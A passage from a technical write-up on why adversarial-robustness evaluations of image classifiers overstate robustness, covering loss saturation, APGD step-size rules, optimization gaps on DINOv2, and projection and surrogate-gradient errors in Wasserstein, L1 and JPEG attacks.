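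Part of the gradient is lost much earlier. Once the logits are about 17 apart, p_y rounds to exactly 1 and the first term of the gradient becomes zero. The remaining term can still guide the search to raise the wrong class's score, but not to lower the correct one's.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). They ran 100 steps of PGD on the original logits and on the same logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every gradient entry was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits made PGD far more effective, although it doesn't change the model's predictions. In their full evaluation, the model's robust accuracy was 79.67% under attacks using cross-entropy and 41.16% under attacks using a loss that avoids the problem.

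One such loss is the margin loss:

max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y

It is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Its gradient is the bracket above, without the probability in front, so confidence doesn't shrink it. The loss still grows and shrinks with the logits, though, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle break it too. They therefore divide by another difference between logits to get the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

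DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 12, 0 and −4, with the correct class first, DLR is −12/16, or −0.75. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives −120/160, which is also −0.75.

Cross-entropy is still useful against randomized defenses, where it did slightly better than DLR in Croce and Hein's tests. The randomness can undo an alteration that only just crosses into the wrong class, so the attack has to keep lowering the model's confidence in the correct class.

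### A high loss without a mistake

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can miss an alteration that fools the model, even with exact arithmetic and a perfect search. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the alteration with the highest cross-entropy need not fool the model. Suppose there are ten classes and two altered copies of a picture. For the first copy, the model gives the correct class 11%, one wrong class 9% and the other eight 10% each, so it answers correctly with a cross-entropy of −ln 0.11, or 2.21. For the second, it gives the correct class 49% and a wrong class 51%, so it answers incorrectly, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. A search for the highest cross-entropy returns the first copy, and the evaluator counts the picture as having survived the attack.

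With K classes, a cross-entropy above ln K guarantees a mistake, because the correct class then has a probability below 1/K and some other class must have a higher one. Below ln 2, the correct class has a probability above one half, so the model must be right. Between these values, the model may be right or wrong. That range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for CIFAR-10's ten classes and from 0.69 to 6.91 for ImageNet's thousand, so there is more room for this error on ImageNet. The example doesn't show how often the error happens on real networks.

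Robey and colleagues propose maximizing the margin zⱼ − z_y separately for each wrong class j and keeping the best result. If the largest margin over all wrong classes and allowed alterations is positive, the alteration that produces it fools the model; otherwise, no allowed alteration does. This removes the mismatch between the loss and the error, but the guarantee holds only for the true maximum, and a gradient search can still stop at a local one.

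BETA (for "best targeted attack") runs one search for each wrong class, so it needs nine searches per picture on CIFAR-10 and would need 999 on ImageNet. It used RMSprop, a standard optimizer, with 30 steps per class and no restarts, and came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models. On models like these, an attack that tries every wrong class seems to have little need for a special step-size rule.

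### How APGD chooses its steps

A fixed step size has to be large enough to cross the set of allowed perturbations and small enough to converge to a maximum of the loss. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps and shrinks them when progress stalls, so the evaluator chooses only the number of steps.

1. The first step size is 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed set.
2. Each update combines three quarters of a normal PGD step with one quarter of the previous move, then returns the result to the allowed set.
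3. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves it if the best loss so far has not improved since then and the step size did not change last time.
4. After halving, the search goes back to the best point it has found and continues from there.

For a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval lets the search explore, and the shorter later ones let it refine its result. In the one-variable example, a search that bounces between 0.4 and 0.5 raises the loss on only half of its steps, so it would fail the 75% test. Halving the step size to 0.05 then moves the search to 0.45, where the model makes a mistake.

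Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on two defenses, each on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran PGD with seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, and at every size it leveled off at a lower loss than APGD, even with 1,000 steps. They then tested 43 models trained for L∞ robustness and averaged the accuracy that remained.

| Loss | Best fixed-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
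| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Switching from fixed steps to APGD lowered the average by 1 to 2 points, while switching APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by 5.5, so the loss mattered more than the step-size rule on these models. Fixed steps sometimes worked better than APGD, mostly with the extreme step size of 2ε on defenses that distort the gradient. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such long steps works there as a kind of informed random search.

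The targeted version of APGD aims at one wrong class at a time. It replaces the numerator of DLR with the gap between the correct class and the target t, and adjusts the denominator to match:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The targeted attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original picture. An untargeted attack pushes toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, which may not be the easiest to reach. For one CIFAR-10 defense, the untargeted DLR attack with five restarts reduced accuracy to 48.41%, while the targeted attack reduced it to 35.93%. The targeted attack did better on 35 of 36 models for color photographs, but usually worse on MNIST.

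AutoAttack combines APGD on cross-entropy, targeted APGD, FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Combining them matters because any one of them can fail badly. For example, a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues (2020) kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under targeted APGD.

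APGD would start with a step of 0.5 on the latent variables of the Elastic attack at medium budget, whereas ImageNet-UA uses a fixed step of 0.003. However, Theau and Ducoffe's runway tests suggest that APGD can still get stuck in local maxima.

### A plateau in the number of steps

The usual check for too few steps is to run the attack for more steps and see whether accuracy falls. In the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues trained models against attacks of 10 steps, or 30 for Elastic because they found it harder to optimize. They evaluated with 200 steps, then repeated this with 50 and found only minor differences.

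This is good evidence that the searches had converged, meaning that more steps of the same kind would have changed little, but it is much weaker evidence that they were strong. Both evaluations used the same loss and aimed at one random wrong class per picture, so a fault in either choice would have affected both in the same way. More steps would also change little in a search that bounces between two points or has a gradient of zero.

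Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 against PGD. Its accuracy was 46.74% under 10 steps of PGD and 45.91% under 40, so PGD appeared to have converged at around 46%. BETA, run for 10 steps per wrong class, lowered accuracy to 43.64%. BETA computes more gradients in total than 40-step PGD, but quadrupling PGD's steps had lowered accuracy by only 0.83 points, and changing the objective lowered it by another 2.27.

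Even a carefully tuned attack can search poorly. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues tuned PGD over a wide range of settings and compared it with their own attack, which starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers toward the original. On a logit pairing model, with a very small L∞ budget, accuracy was 53.3% under tuned PGD and 42.5% under their attack. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 57.1% and 57.0%, so an evaluator who had checked PGD only on that network would have had no reason to doubt it.

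The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA plots accuracy, averaged over the eight core attacks and all the models in the benchmark, against the amount of optimization. Accuracy falls as optimization increases, so more steps do make the attacks stronger on average. But the average can keep falling even if the search has stalled on one model. The CIFAR-10 version uses far fewer steps for some attacks, with 30 for Elastic and 20 for Snow.

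### The DINOv2 result

Kaufmann and colleagues found a model like that, the large version of DINOv2, at the top of their own benchmark. DINOv2 image networks learn from large collections of unlabeled pictures, with no adversarial training. The large version did surprisingly well under plain L∞ PGD, so they attacked it again with the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, and did the same to a ResNet-50 with L∞ adversarial training. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent.

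| Model | Attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | PGD | 16.7 | 15.3 | 14.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | APGD, cross-entropy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | both APGD attacks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | PGD | 46.8 | 38.9 | 23.9 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | APGD, cross-entropy | 46.2 | 37.9 | 22.6 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | both APGD attacks | 43.6 | 33.8 | 18.4 |

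Since DINOv2's accuracy fell to zero, the whole of its PGD score was optimization gap. For the ResNet-50 at 4/255, the stronger attacks found a gap of only 5.1 points. The PGD settings were the same for both models, so a test on the ResNet-50 would have made them look nearly adequate. (DINOv2's score also barely moved when the budget quadrupled, which is a warning sign in itself.)

PGD's 50 steps of 0.004 could cross the allowed set several times, so too little distance can't explain the failure. On full ImageNet, APGD fooled the model on nearly all the remaining images while still using cross-entropy, so most of the failure came from how PGD updated the images rather than from the loss. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size, since APGD also adds momentum and returns to its best point.

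The loss or the choice of target mattered more on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The large DINOv2 model's accuracy was 37.7% to 42.3% under PGD and 14.5% to 20.0% under APGD with cross-entropy, and only the targeted attack reduced it to 0.0%.

The L∞ result shows that PGD with fixed step sizes can fail completely on DINOv2. PGD with fixed step sizes also produced the model's UA2 of 27.7, so that score is an upper bound, and there is little evidence that it is tight. The L∞ result doesn't show that the score is wrong, because the APGD runs covered only pixel changes, while the held-out attacks search different sets with step sizes that Kaufmann and colleagues tuned for each attack.

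The JPEG score is the most specific reason to doubt DINOv2's UA2. Of the eight attacks, JPEG is the closest to a plain L∞ attack because it makes L∞-limited changes to the image's compressed code. Three other modern networks without adversarial training, two ConvNeXt-V2 models and a Swin model, had 0.0% accuracy under both JPEG and plain L∞ PGD. DINOv2 had 14.3% under JPEG and 15.3% under L∞ PGD, and the L∞ PGD figure turned out to be entirely optimization gap. If the JPEG figure is too, DINOv2's UA2 falls to 25.9.

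The Elastic results are less clear. DINOv2 kept 42.6% under this attack, but the larger ConvNeXt-V2 model kept 42.5%, so DINOv2's score doesn't stand out. Either both models have some real robustness to warps, or the attack's search is too weak against both.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that future work compare against AutoAttack instead of basic PGD. Doing so for the held-out attacks would first require adapting APGD to their latent variables.

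## Errors in keeping an attack within its budget

PGD ends each step with a projection, which replaces the current point w with the nearest point in the allowed set S:

proj(w) = the z in S that minimizes ‖w − z‖₂²

An L∞ budget limits each entry of the perturbation separately, so clipping takes one line of code. Scaling the perturbation down to fit an L2 budget is almost as easy. Many other budgets constrain the entries jointly in more complicated ways, so finding the nearest allowed point is a separate optimization problem after every step, and attack designers often settle for an approximate solution.

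If the approximation lands too far inside the set, the attack never reaches some allowed alterations, and the measured robust accuracy is too high. If it lands outside the set, the measured accuracy can be too low.

The eight core attacks in ImageNet-UA (2023) bound their latent variables with an L∞ or L2 norm, so it is easy to project them back into the budget. Projection is much harder for Wasserstein attacks, which move brightness around an image.

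### Wasserstein distance

Suppose each pixel holds an amount of mass equal to its brightness. The Wasserstein distance between two pictures with the same total mass is the least it costs to turn one into the other by moving mass, where moving one unit by one pixel costs 1. For pictures x and z,

W(x, z) = min over Π ≥ 0 of Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ and Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = zⱼ

The transport plan Π is a table of the mass Πᵢⱼ that moves from each pixel i to each pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The budget ε is relative to the picture's total mass, so ε = 0.005 lets an attack move 0.5% of the mass by one pixel, or 0.25% by two. Sliding a picture sideways by one pixel is a small change by this measure, even though it can turn individual pixels from black to white.

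Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, used the Wasserstein distance as an attack budget. Even measuring this distance requires solving an optimization problem with one variable for every pair of pixels, or 614,656 variables for an MNIST digit. They reduced this to about 19,600 by letting mass move only within a 5 × 5 window around its starting pixel. They still considered an exact projection after every step too slow, so they solved an easier problem.

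### Projected Sinkhorn

The exact projection minimizes ½‖w − z‖² over all pictures z within the budget. Wong and colleagues added a second term, called entropic regularization, and minimized

½‖w − z‖² + γ Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ

The new term is smallest when each pixel's mass spreads evenly over its possible destinations, and γ sets the term's weight. With this term, a fast method called projected Sinkhorn can solve the problem by cycling through three updates. It rescales the rows of the plan to match the original picture, rescales the columns to match the new one, and adjusts a penalty on transport until the total cost fits the budget. On CIFAR-10 this takes 30 to 40 cycles.

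Wong and colleagues pointed out that the result always stays within the budget, because the approximation affects only which allowed picture the method returns. The projection can therefore make the attack too weak, but not too strong. The researchers did notice that a large γ blurred the pictures and made adversarial examples harder to find, and they set γ to 1/1,000 for MNIST and 1/3,000 for CIFAR-10. The attack looked strong with these settings, lowering an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% at a radius of 0.1.

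### A projection that pulls the attack inward

*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) tested the projection on a problem with a known answer. It generated two random 20 × 20 images, a and b, 0.797 apart, and projected b onto the set of images within a given radius of a. With a radius of 0.5, the result should lie on the edge of the set, at a distance of 0.500 from a. With a radius of 1.0, b is already inside the set and should not move. The table gives the distance from a after projection.

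| Radius | Strongest regularization | Medium | Weakest that ran | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.267 | 0.402 | 0.437 | 0.500 |
| 1.0 | 0.356 | 0.498 | 0.555 | 0.797 |

Every time, Projected Sinkhorn returned a point too close to a, even when b needed no projection. In an attack, a is the clean image, so each projection undoes part of the attack's progress.

The cause is the relative size of the two terms. When a CIFAR-10 picture is scaled to a total mass of 1, its 3,072 values average 1/3,072. If w and z differ by 10% in every value, the distance term is only about 0.0000016. A budget of 0.005 is enough for every pixel to leak 0.5% of its mass to its four neighbors, which lowers the entropy term by about 0.000013 when γ is 1/3,000. This drop is eight times the distance term, so the projection lowers its objective more by leaking mass than by staying close to w. Most of the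 leaks cancel out. When two equally bright neighbors swap mass, the plan uses up budget but the picture stays the same.

At edges, more mass flows from the bright side to the dark side than back, so the leaks don't cancel. This explains why Wong and colleagues found that their alterations followed the shapes in the picture, which they took to be a property of Wasserstein attacks. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect by raising the regularization in their attack. With little regularization, the alterations moved only a few pixels and didn't follow the shapes.

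An inward pull also limits how far the attack can get, however long it runs. In the test with radius 1.0, projection with the weakest regularization kept 70% of the distance. If every projection did the same, an attack that moved outward by 0.01 per step would settle at a distance of about 0.023, where each projection cancels the step's gain. Only longer steps would get it farther. Wu and colleagues saw this in practice when the Sinkhorn attack barely lowered accuracy with small steps, and made progress with large ones but had a loss that fluctuated.

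Reducing γ helps, but the method then needs more cycles, and at 1/20,000 it broke down numerically both in this test and on CIFAR-10.

### Exact projection

Wu and colleagues searched directly over the transport plan Π. Π is the latent variable, in the terms used for other held-out attacks, and its column sums form the altered image. A gradient step raises the entries that send mass to pixels where more brightness increases the loss. The plan must then be adjusted so that each row again sums to the original pixel's mass and the total transport cost fits the budget. Their method, dual projection, does this by applying a penalty λ to transport and searching for the right value of λ.

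1. Set λ halfway between a lower and an upper limit, and subtract λCᵢⱼ from every entry of the plan.
2. Project each row separately onto the nonnegative rows with the right total. This has a fast exact solution, which shifts the whole row by a constant and sets negative entries to zero.
3. Add up the transport cost. If it exceeds the budget, the price was too low and λ becomes the new lower limit. Otherwise λ becomes the new upper limit.
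4. Repeat until the limits nearly meet, and use the upper one, which keeps the cost within the budget.

Each round halves the range of possible prices, so 15 rounds are usually enough.

### Frank-Wolfe

The Frank-Wolfe method, from 1956, needs no projection. At each step it replaces the loss with a straight-line approximation, finds the allowed plan Π̂ that maximizes this approximation, and moves part of the way there:

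Πₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜ)Πₜ + ηₜΠ̂, with ηₜ = 2/(t + 1)

The allowed plans form a convex set, meaning that any point on a straight line between two of them is also allowed. The search therefore never leaves the set.

Finding Π̂ again means choosing a penalty on transport, with each pixel sending its mass to the destination that offers the most gain after the penalty. Ties between destinations can push the attack over budget. Suppose a pixel holds one unit of mass, moving it to a neighbor gains 2, and the budget allows only half of it to move. The right penalty is 2, at which moving and staying are equally good. A tiny rounding error can then send the whole unit to the neighbor, using twice the budget. Wu and colleagues add a little entropic regularization to break such ties smoothly. Here it only blurs the direction of each step and does not replace the current plan with a blurred one.

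In the test with the known answer, both methods gave 0.500 and 0.797.

### The effect on measured accuracy

Wu and colleagues ran the attacks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues had used. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with projected Sinkhorn, γ = 1/3,000 | 93.0 | 85.7 |
| PGD with projected Sinkhorn, γ = 1/10,000 | 89.9 | 65.6 |
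| Frank-Wolfe | 33.5 | 3.7 |
| PGD with exact projection | 30.3 | 3.4 |

At radius 0.005, the original attack had an optimization gap of at least 82.3 percentage points. The exact version reduced accuracy to nearly the 3% that Wong and colleagues had reported, using a twentieth of their budget. On 100 ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 kept 38.1% accuracy under the best Sinkhorn setting and 7.0% under each of the two new attacks.

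Weaker regularization alone accounts for 20.1 points of the CIFAR-10 drop. The other 62.2 points are not all due to projection, because the attacks also took different steps. The Sinkhorn attack used only the sign of each gradient entry, while the exact one kept the relative sizes. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) compared different steps against the MNIST model that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained. At a radius of about 0.13, the model kept 94% accuracy under the original attack, 88% with larger steps, and 39% when the larger steps also used the sizes of the gradient entries.

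Wu and colleagues' exact attack left an MNIST model from the same source with 1.1% accuracy at a radius of only 0.1. A larger radius can't make a model more robust, so if the two groups attacked the same weights, even the stronger attack's 39% was at least 37.9 points too high.

Adversarial training is also weaker when it uses a weak attack. Wu and colleagues trained models with Frank-Wolfe and compared them with the models that Wong and colleagues had trained with projected Sinkhorn. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy across the three attacks.

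| Dataset and radius | Trained with projected Sinkhorn | Trained with Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 41.2% | 56.8% |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 0.6% | 59.7% |

The comparison is imperfect because the older models trained on a range of budgets and the newer ones on a single budget. But the MNIST model trained with projected Sinkhorn scored 86.5% under that attack and 0.6% under the exact one, so nearly all of its apparent robustness came from the weak search. At a radius of 0.2, it scored 0.8% under the exact attack, while a model with no adversarial training scored 13.3%.

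### Attacks that leave the allowed set

A transport plan can move so much mass onto one pixel that it becomes brighter than white, and Wu and colleagues' exact attack often did this. When they did not enforce valid pixel values, the attack reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at radius 0.005 to 0.2%, compared with 3.4% when they did. On MNIST, which has many white pixels, dropping this constraint lowered accuracy at radius 0.1 from 63.4% to 42.6%. The lower figures are for a larger set that includes invalid images, so they are not upper bounds on robustness over the valid images alone.

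Lp attacks keep pixel values valid by clipping them to the range from 0 to 1. The original picture is already in that range, so clipping can only bring a pixel closer to its original value and never increases the size of the change. With a Wasserstein budget, clipping removes mass, and the distance is undefined for pictures with different totals. Scaling the clipped picture back up to the old total doesn't help much, since it spreads the missing mass over the whole picture, and some of it ends up far from where it started.

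The original attack of Wong and colleagues clipped its pictures to the pixel limit, but its weak projection often used less than half of the budget, so the clipped pictures rarely went over budget. When Hu and colleagues made the attack stronger, they found that clipping put the pictures over budget by 50% on average, and in some cases by more than 200%. They fixed this by building the pixel limit into the projection.

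Wu and colleagues enforce the budget only once, at the end of the attack, because their method of enforcing it is slow. The search therefore ignores the budget, and the final correction can reverse its progress. On the MNIST model trained with projected Sinkhorn, accuracy under Frank-Wolfe rose from 4.8% at radius 0.1 to 39.6% at radius 0.5. A larger budget can't raise true robust accuracy, and PGD with exact projection reduced the same model's accuracy to 0.6% at radius 0.5. The Frank-Wolfe score at that radius was therefore at least 39 points too high, even though its images were within the budget.

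The definition of the budget can have a hole in it as well. Wong and colleagues defined their distance on pictures scaled to a total mass of 1, which ignores overall brightness. Hu and colleagues divided every pixel of the MNIST test digits by 30. The distance was zero, yet an adversarially trained model misclassified 86% of the digits. They closed the hole by requiring the altered picture to keep the original's total mass. (A white stroke dimmed that much is almost black, so a person might struggle to read it too.)

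An evaluator therefore has to check the budget and the pixel values on the final picture, after any clipping, preferably with separate code. Wu and colleagues did this for 100 MNIST digits at a budget of 0.5, computing the exact distances with a standard linear programming solver. The distances below are averages, and the other two columns give the worst values in the batch.

| Attack | Distance from original | Brightest pixel | Mass above the pixel limit |
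|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with projected Sinkhorn | 0.110 | 1.47 | 3.6% |
| Exact PGD, limit not enforced | 0.493 | 4.12 | 15.8% |
| Exact PGD, limit enforced | 0.445 | 1.00 | under 0.001% |
| Frank-Wolfe, limit not enforced | 0.428 | 3.96 | 10.4% |
| Frank-Wolfe, limit enforced | 0.399 | 1.00 | under 0.001% |

The Sinkhorn attack used only 22% of its budget and still produced invalid pixels. All five attacks would have passed a check that tested only whether the distance was below 0.5.

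### The L1 ball and the pixel range

An L1 ball (a limit on the sum of the absolute changes) is fairly easy to project onto by itself, but the pixel range makes the projection harder. A common L1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, but no single value can change by more than 1, so the range excludes much of the ball. Older attacks projected onto the ball first and then clipped to the range, which can leave part of the budget unused.

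Suppose two pixels both start at 0.5, the L1 budget is 1, and a step proposes to raise them by 2 and 0.5. Projecting onto the L1 ball alone raises the first pixel by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Clipping the first pixel to its maximum value of 1 then cuts its change to 0.5, so half of the budget goes unused. The exact projection applies both limits together and raises each pixel by 0.5, using the full budget.

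L1 was one of the six held-out attacks in the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA. Kang and colleagues considered earlier L1 attacks too heuristic and used Frank-Wolfe instead. This avoids the projection, but the linear step still has to respect the pixel range. If the step only has to stay within the L1 ball, it puts the whole budget on the one value with the steepest gradient. One of their training budgets was 612,000 on a scale where a single value can change by at most 255, so nearly all of such a step would be useless. If the step also has to respect the pixel range, the best one changes each value as far as the range allows, starting with the steepest gradients, until the budget runs out.

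In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) derived that step and an exact projection that takes about as long as projecting onto the ball alone. They proved that projecting and then clipping never lands farther from the original picture than the exact projection does, and that under mild conditions it lands strictly closer. In simulations, this shortfall was largest for steps that changed fewer than 50 values. SLIDE, an older L1 attack, changes 31 at a time on CIFAR-10.

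They then built an L1 version of AutoAttack and ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at a budget of 12. Two models by Maini and colleagues, with reported accuracies of 54.0% and 53.0%, scored 46.8% and 46.5%. A model by Xu and Yang fell from a reported 59.6% to 7.6%.

Only part of these drops comes from the projection. The new attack also adapts its step size and the number of values it changes, and the combined test includes several other attacks. When Croce and Hein put the exact projection into the older attacks and changed nothing else, those attacks improved only slightly. So the inward bias weakened these attacks far less than the Wasserstein results might suggest.

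Their attack also exceeds the budget on purpose. It runs the first 30% of its steps in a ball with three times the permitted radius and the next 30% in a ball with twice that radius, then projects the result into the permitted set and continues from there. This is legitimate because only the final image has to be within the budget, and it gave better results than staying within the budget throughout.

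## Attacks whose own transformation blocks the gradient

PGD over latent variables needs to know how the loss changes with δ. The chain rule gives this slope as a product of two factors:

∂L/∂δ = (∂x′/∂δ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂x′, with x′ = A(x, δ)

The gradient that the attack follows is the product of two factors. The first, ∂x′/∂δ, is the effect of each latent variable on the pixels, and it comes from the attack alone. The second is the effect of each pixel on the loss, and it comes from the classifier. If the first factor is zero, the search never leaves its starting point, however smooth the classifier is. Attack designers can fix this without changing the model, but the fix may give the search a misleading gradient or reduce the set of images it can reach.

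### Rounding and surrogate gradients

Rounding turns every number between 1.5 and 2.5 into 2. A small change to 2.3 doesn't change the result, so the derivative there is zero. It is also zero everywhere except at the halfway points, where the result jumps and the derivative is undefined.

An attack might change a single coefficient, which the transformation divides by 10, rounds and multiplies by 10 again. The coefficient starts at 23 and comes out as 20. The model makes a mistake if the output is 30. The budget allows a change of up to 4, so the attack could cause this mistake by raising the coefficient above 25. The loss rises by 0.1 for each unit of output, but backpropagation multiplies this by the slope of the rounding, which is 0, so the gradient is 0.1 × 0 = 0. PGD therefore stays at 23, and the model still classifies the image correctly.

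A surrogate gradient replaces the useless derivative with the slope of a smoother function. The simplest kind is the straight-through estimator, which rounds as usual when computing the picture but uses a slope of 1 when computing the gradient. The gradient is then 0.1. With sign-based steps of 0.8, the coefficient moves to 23.8, 24.6 and 25.4, and the third value rounds to 30. The loss doesn't change during the first two steps. A rule like APGD's, which shortens the steps when the loss stops rising, could therefore shorten them too early on an attack with few latent variables.

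In 2017, Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, used a cubic curve instead. With ⌊u⌉ for the nearest whole number to u, their stand-in is

r(u) = ⌊u⌉ + (u − ⌊u⌉)³, which has the slope 3(u − ⌊u⌉)²

The approximation never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. Its slope grows as a number gets closer to rounding the other way, from 0.27 at u = 2.3 to 0.63 at 2.46. The slope is zero at whole numbers, where a small change is least likely to affect the rounded value. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) describes another option from learned compression that replaces rounding with random noise as wide as one rounding step.

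### JPEG compression

JPEG compression contains exactly this kind of rounding. It works as follows.

1. Convert each pixel from red, green and blue to one brightness value and two color values.
2. Average the color values over squares of 2 × 2 pixels, because people see less detail in color than in brightness.
3. Cut each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT). This rewrites the 64 values as 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern, from coarse to fine.
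4. Divide each coefficient by an entry in a quantization table and round the result. The entries are generally larger for fine patterns, and a lower quality setting makes them all larger.
5. Pack the whole numbers into a file without losing anything.
6. To decode the file, multiply by the table entries and reverse the first three steps.

An attack can ignore the packing because it loses no information. The other steps are linear, apart from the rounding in step 4 and some rounding and clipping of table entries and pixel values. In the backward pass, the division by the table cancels the multiplication, and the DCT cancels its inverse. If the rounding is given a straight-through slope of 1, the gradient reaches the pixels almost as if there were no compression, and it contains no information about which coefficients the rounding will erase.

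The cubic's gradient is larger for coefficients where a change is more likely to survive rounding. A fine-pattern coefficient of 5 divided by its table entry of 99 gives 0.05, where the cubic's slope is 0.008. A coarse-pattern coefficient of 23 divided by its entry of 10 gives 2.3, where the slope is about 35 times as large. But in a picture that has just been through the same compression, almost all the divided coefficients are near whole numbers, where the slope is close to zero, so an attack on it needs a random start.

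Shin and Song tested their stand-in on a ResNet-50 that compressed every picture before classifying it. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ten sign-based steps and an L∞ budget of 1/255, then measured accuracy with a real JPEG codec. The table's columns show the compression the model actually used, and its entries are accuracy in percent.

| How the attack computed its gradient | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
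|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| Ignoring JPEG | 1.6 | 34.6 | 47.4 | 52.0 |
| Through the stand-in at quality 25 | 62.2 | 51.8 | 46.6 | 12.9 |
| Through four versions at once | 9.1 | 18.0 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

At quality 25, the attack that ignored JPEG had an optimization gap of at least 39.1 points. The stand-in closed that gap only when its quality setting matched the real one. An attack aimed at quality 25 barely hurt the model without JPEG compression. An attack that combined gradients from all three quality settings and from the model without compression worked fairly well in every case, but was weaker than a correctly matched one.

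The difference was even larger when the attack had to make the classifier predict one particular wrong class. With a budget of 7/255 and JPEG quality 25, the attack that ignored JPEG succeeded on 0.1% of images and the combined attack on 69.1%.

In these tests the compression was part of the system under attack, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues made it part of the attack. ImageNet-UA's JPEG attack changes the DCT coefficients within an L∞ budget and then decodes them, using Shin and Song's ideas to get a gradient through the rounding. In a test on 1,000 images, a standard ResNet-50 had 75.2% accuracy on unaltered images, 74.3% when the coefficients were changed at random, and 0.0% after the gradient search, so the gradient clearly gets through on that model. A stronger search could not lower that score any further, but it might lower the 52.6% that an adversarially trained vision transformer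 keeps under the same attack.

A benchmark may define its attack with the smooth approximation of JPEG throughout. The altered images may then be ones that no real JPEG file could store, which is acceptable for a held-out attack as long as everyone uses the same function A. Testing whether an attack survives real compression requires running the final image through a real codec. This matters in practice because JPEG is part of almost every web application, as Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos point out in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*.

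### How much the choice of surrogate matters

*Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models* (Reich, 2023) compared five stand-ins for rounding inside the same differentiable JPEG. The attack took ten sign-based steps, with an L∞ budget of 3 out of 255, against a ResNet-50 that classified compressed pictures. The test used 5,000 ImageNet pictures, quality settings from 1 to 99, and a real codec for the final scores. The similarity column gives PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error where higher is better, for 14 other pictures.

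| Stand-in for rounding | Similarity to real JPEG (dB) | Accuracy, qualities 1–99 | Accuracy, qualities 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 66.83% | 33.36% |
| Fourier series | 41.28 | 39.53% | 20.16% |
| Linear, slope 0.1 | 42.37 | 25.69% | 22.41% |
| Tanh | 38.51 | 22.52% | 15.20% |
| Sigmoid | 42.29 | 20.28% | 6.34% |
| Cubic | 42.60 | 14.39% | 7.97% |

Every row used the same model, images, budget and number of steps. An evaluator who chose the Fourier series would have overstated robustness by at least 25.14 points.

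The Fourier stand-in approximates the staircase of rounding by adding ten sine waves to a straight line. It follows the staircase closely but wiggles on the flat parts. Its slope there is −1 at 2.05, +1 at 2.10, −1 at 2.15 and so on, so a coefficient's gradient often has the wrong sign. Reich blames this wiggling for the poor results of an earlier differentiable JPEG that used the same series.

How closely a stand-in matches the real operation is a poor guide to the quality of its gradient. The Fourier version produced more accurate images than the tanh version by almost 3 dB, yet its attack left accuracy 17 points higher. Theau and Ducoffe checked the stand-in in their runway system only by its outputs, and the Fourier version would have passed that check too.

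The cubic was best overall, but the sigmoid was better at the strongest compression. Running both attacks on each picture and counting a success if either one fools the model would take twice as much compute, and could only lower the robustness score or leave it unchanged.

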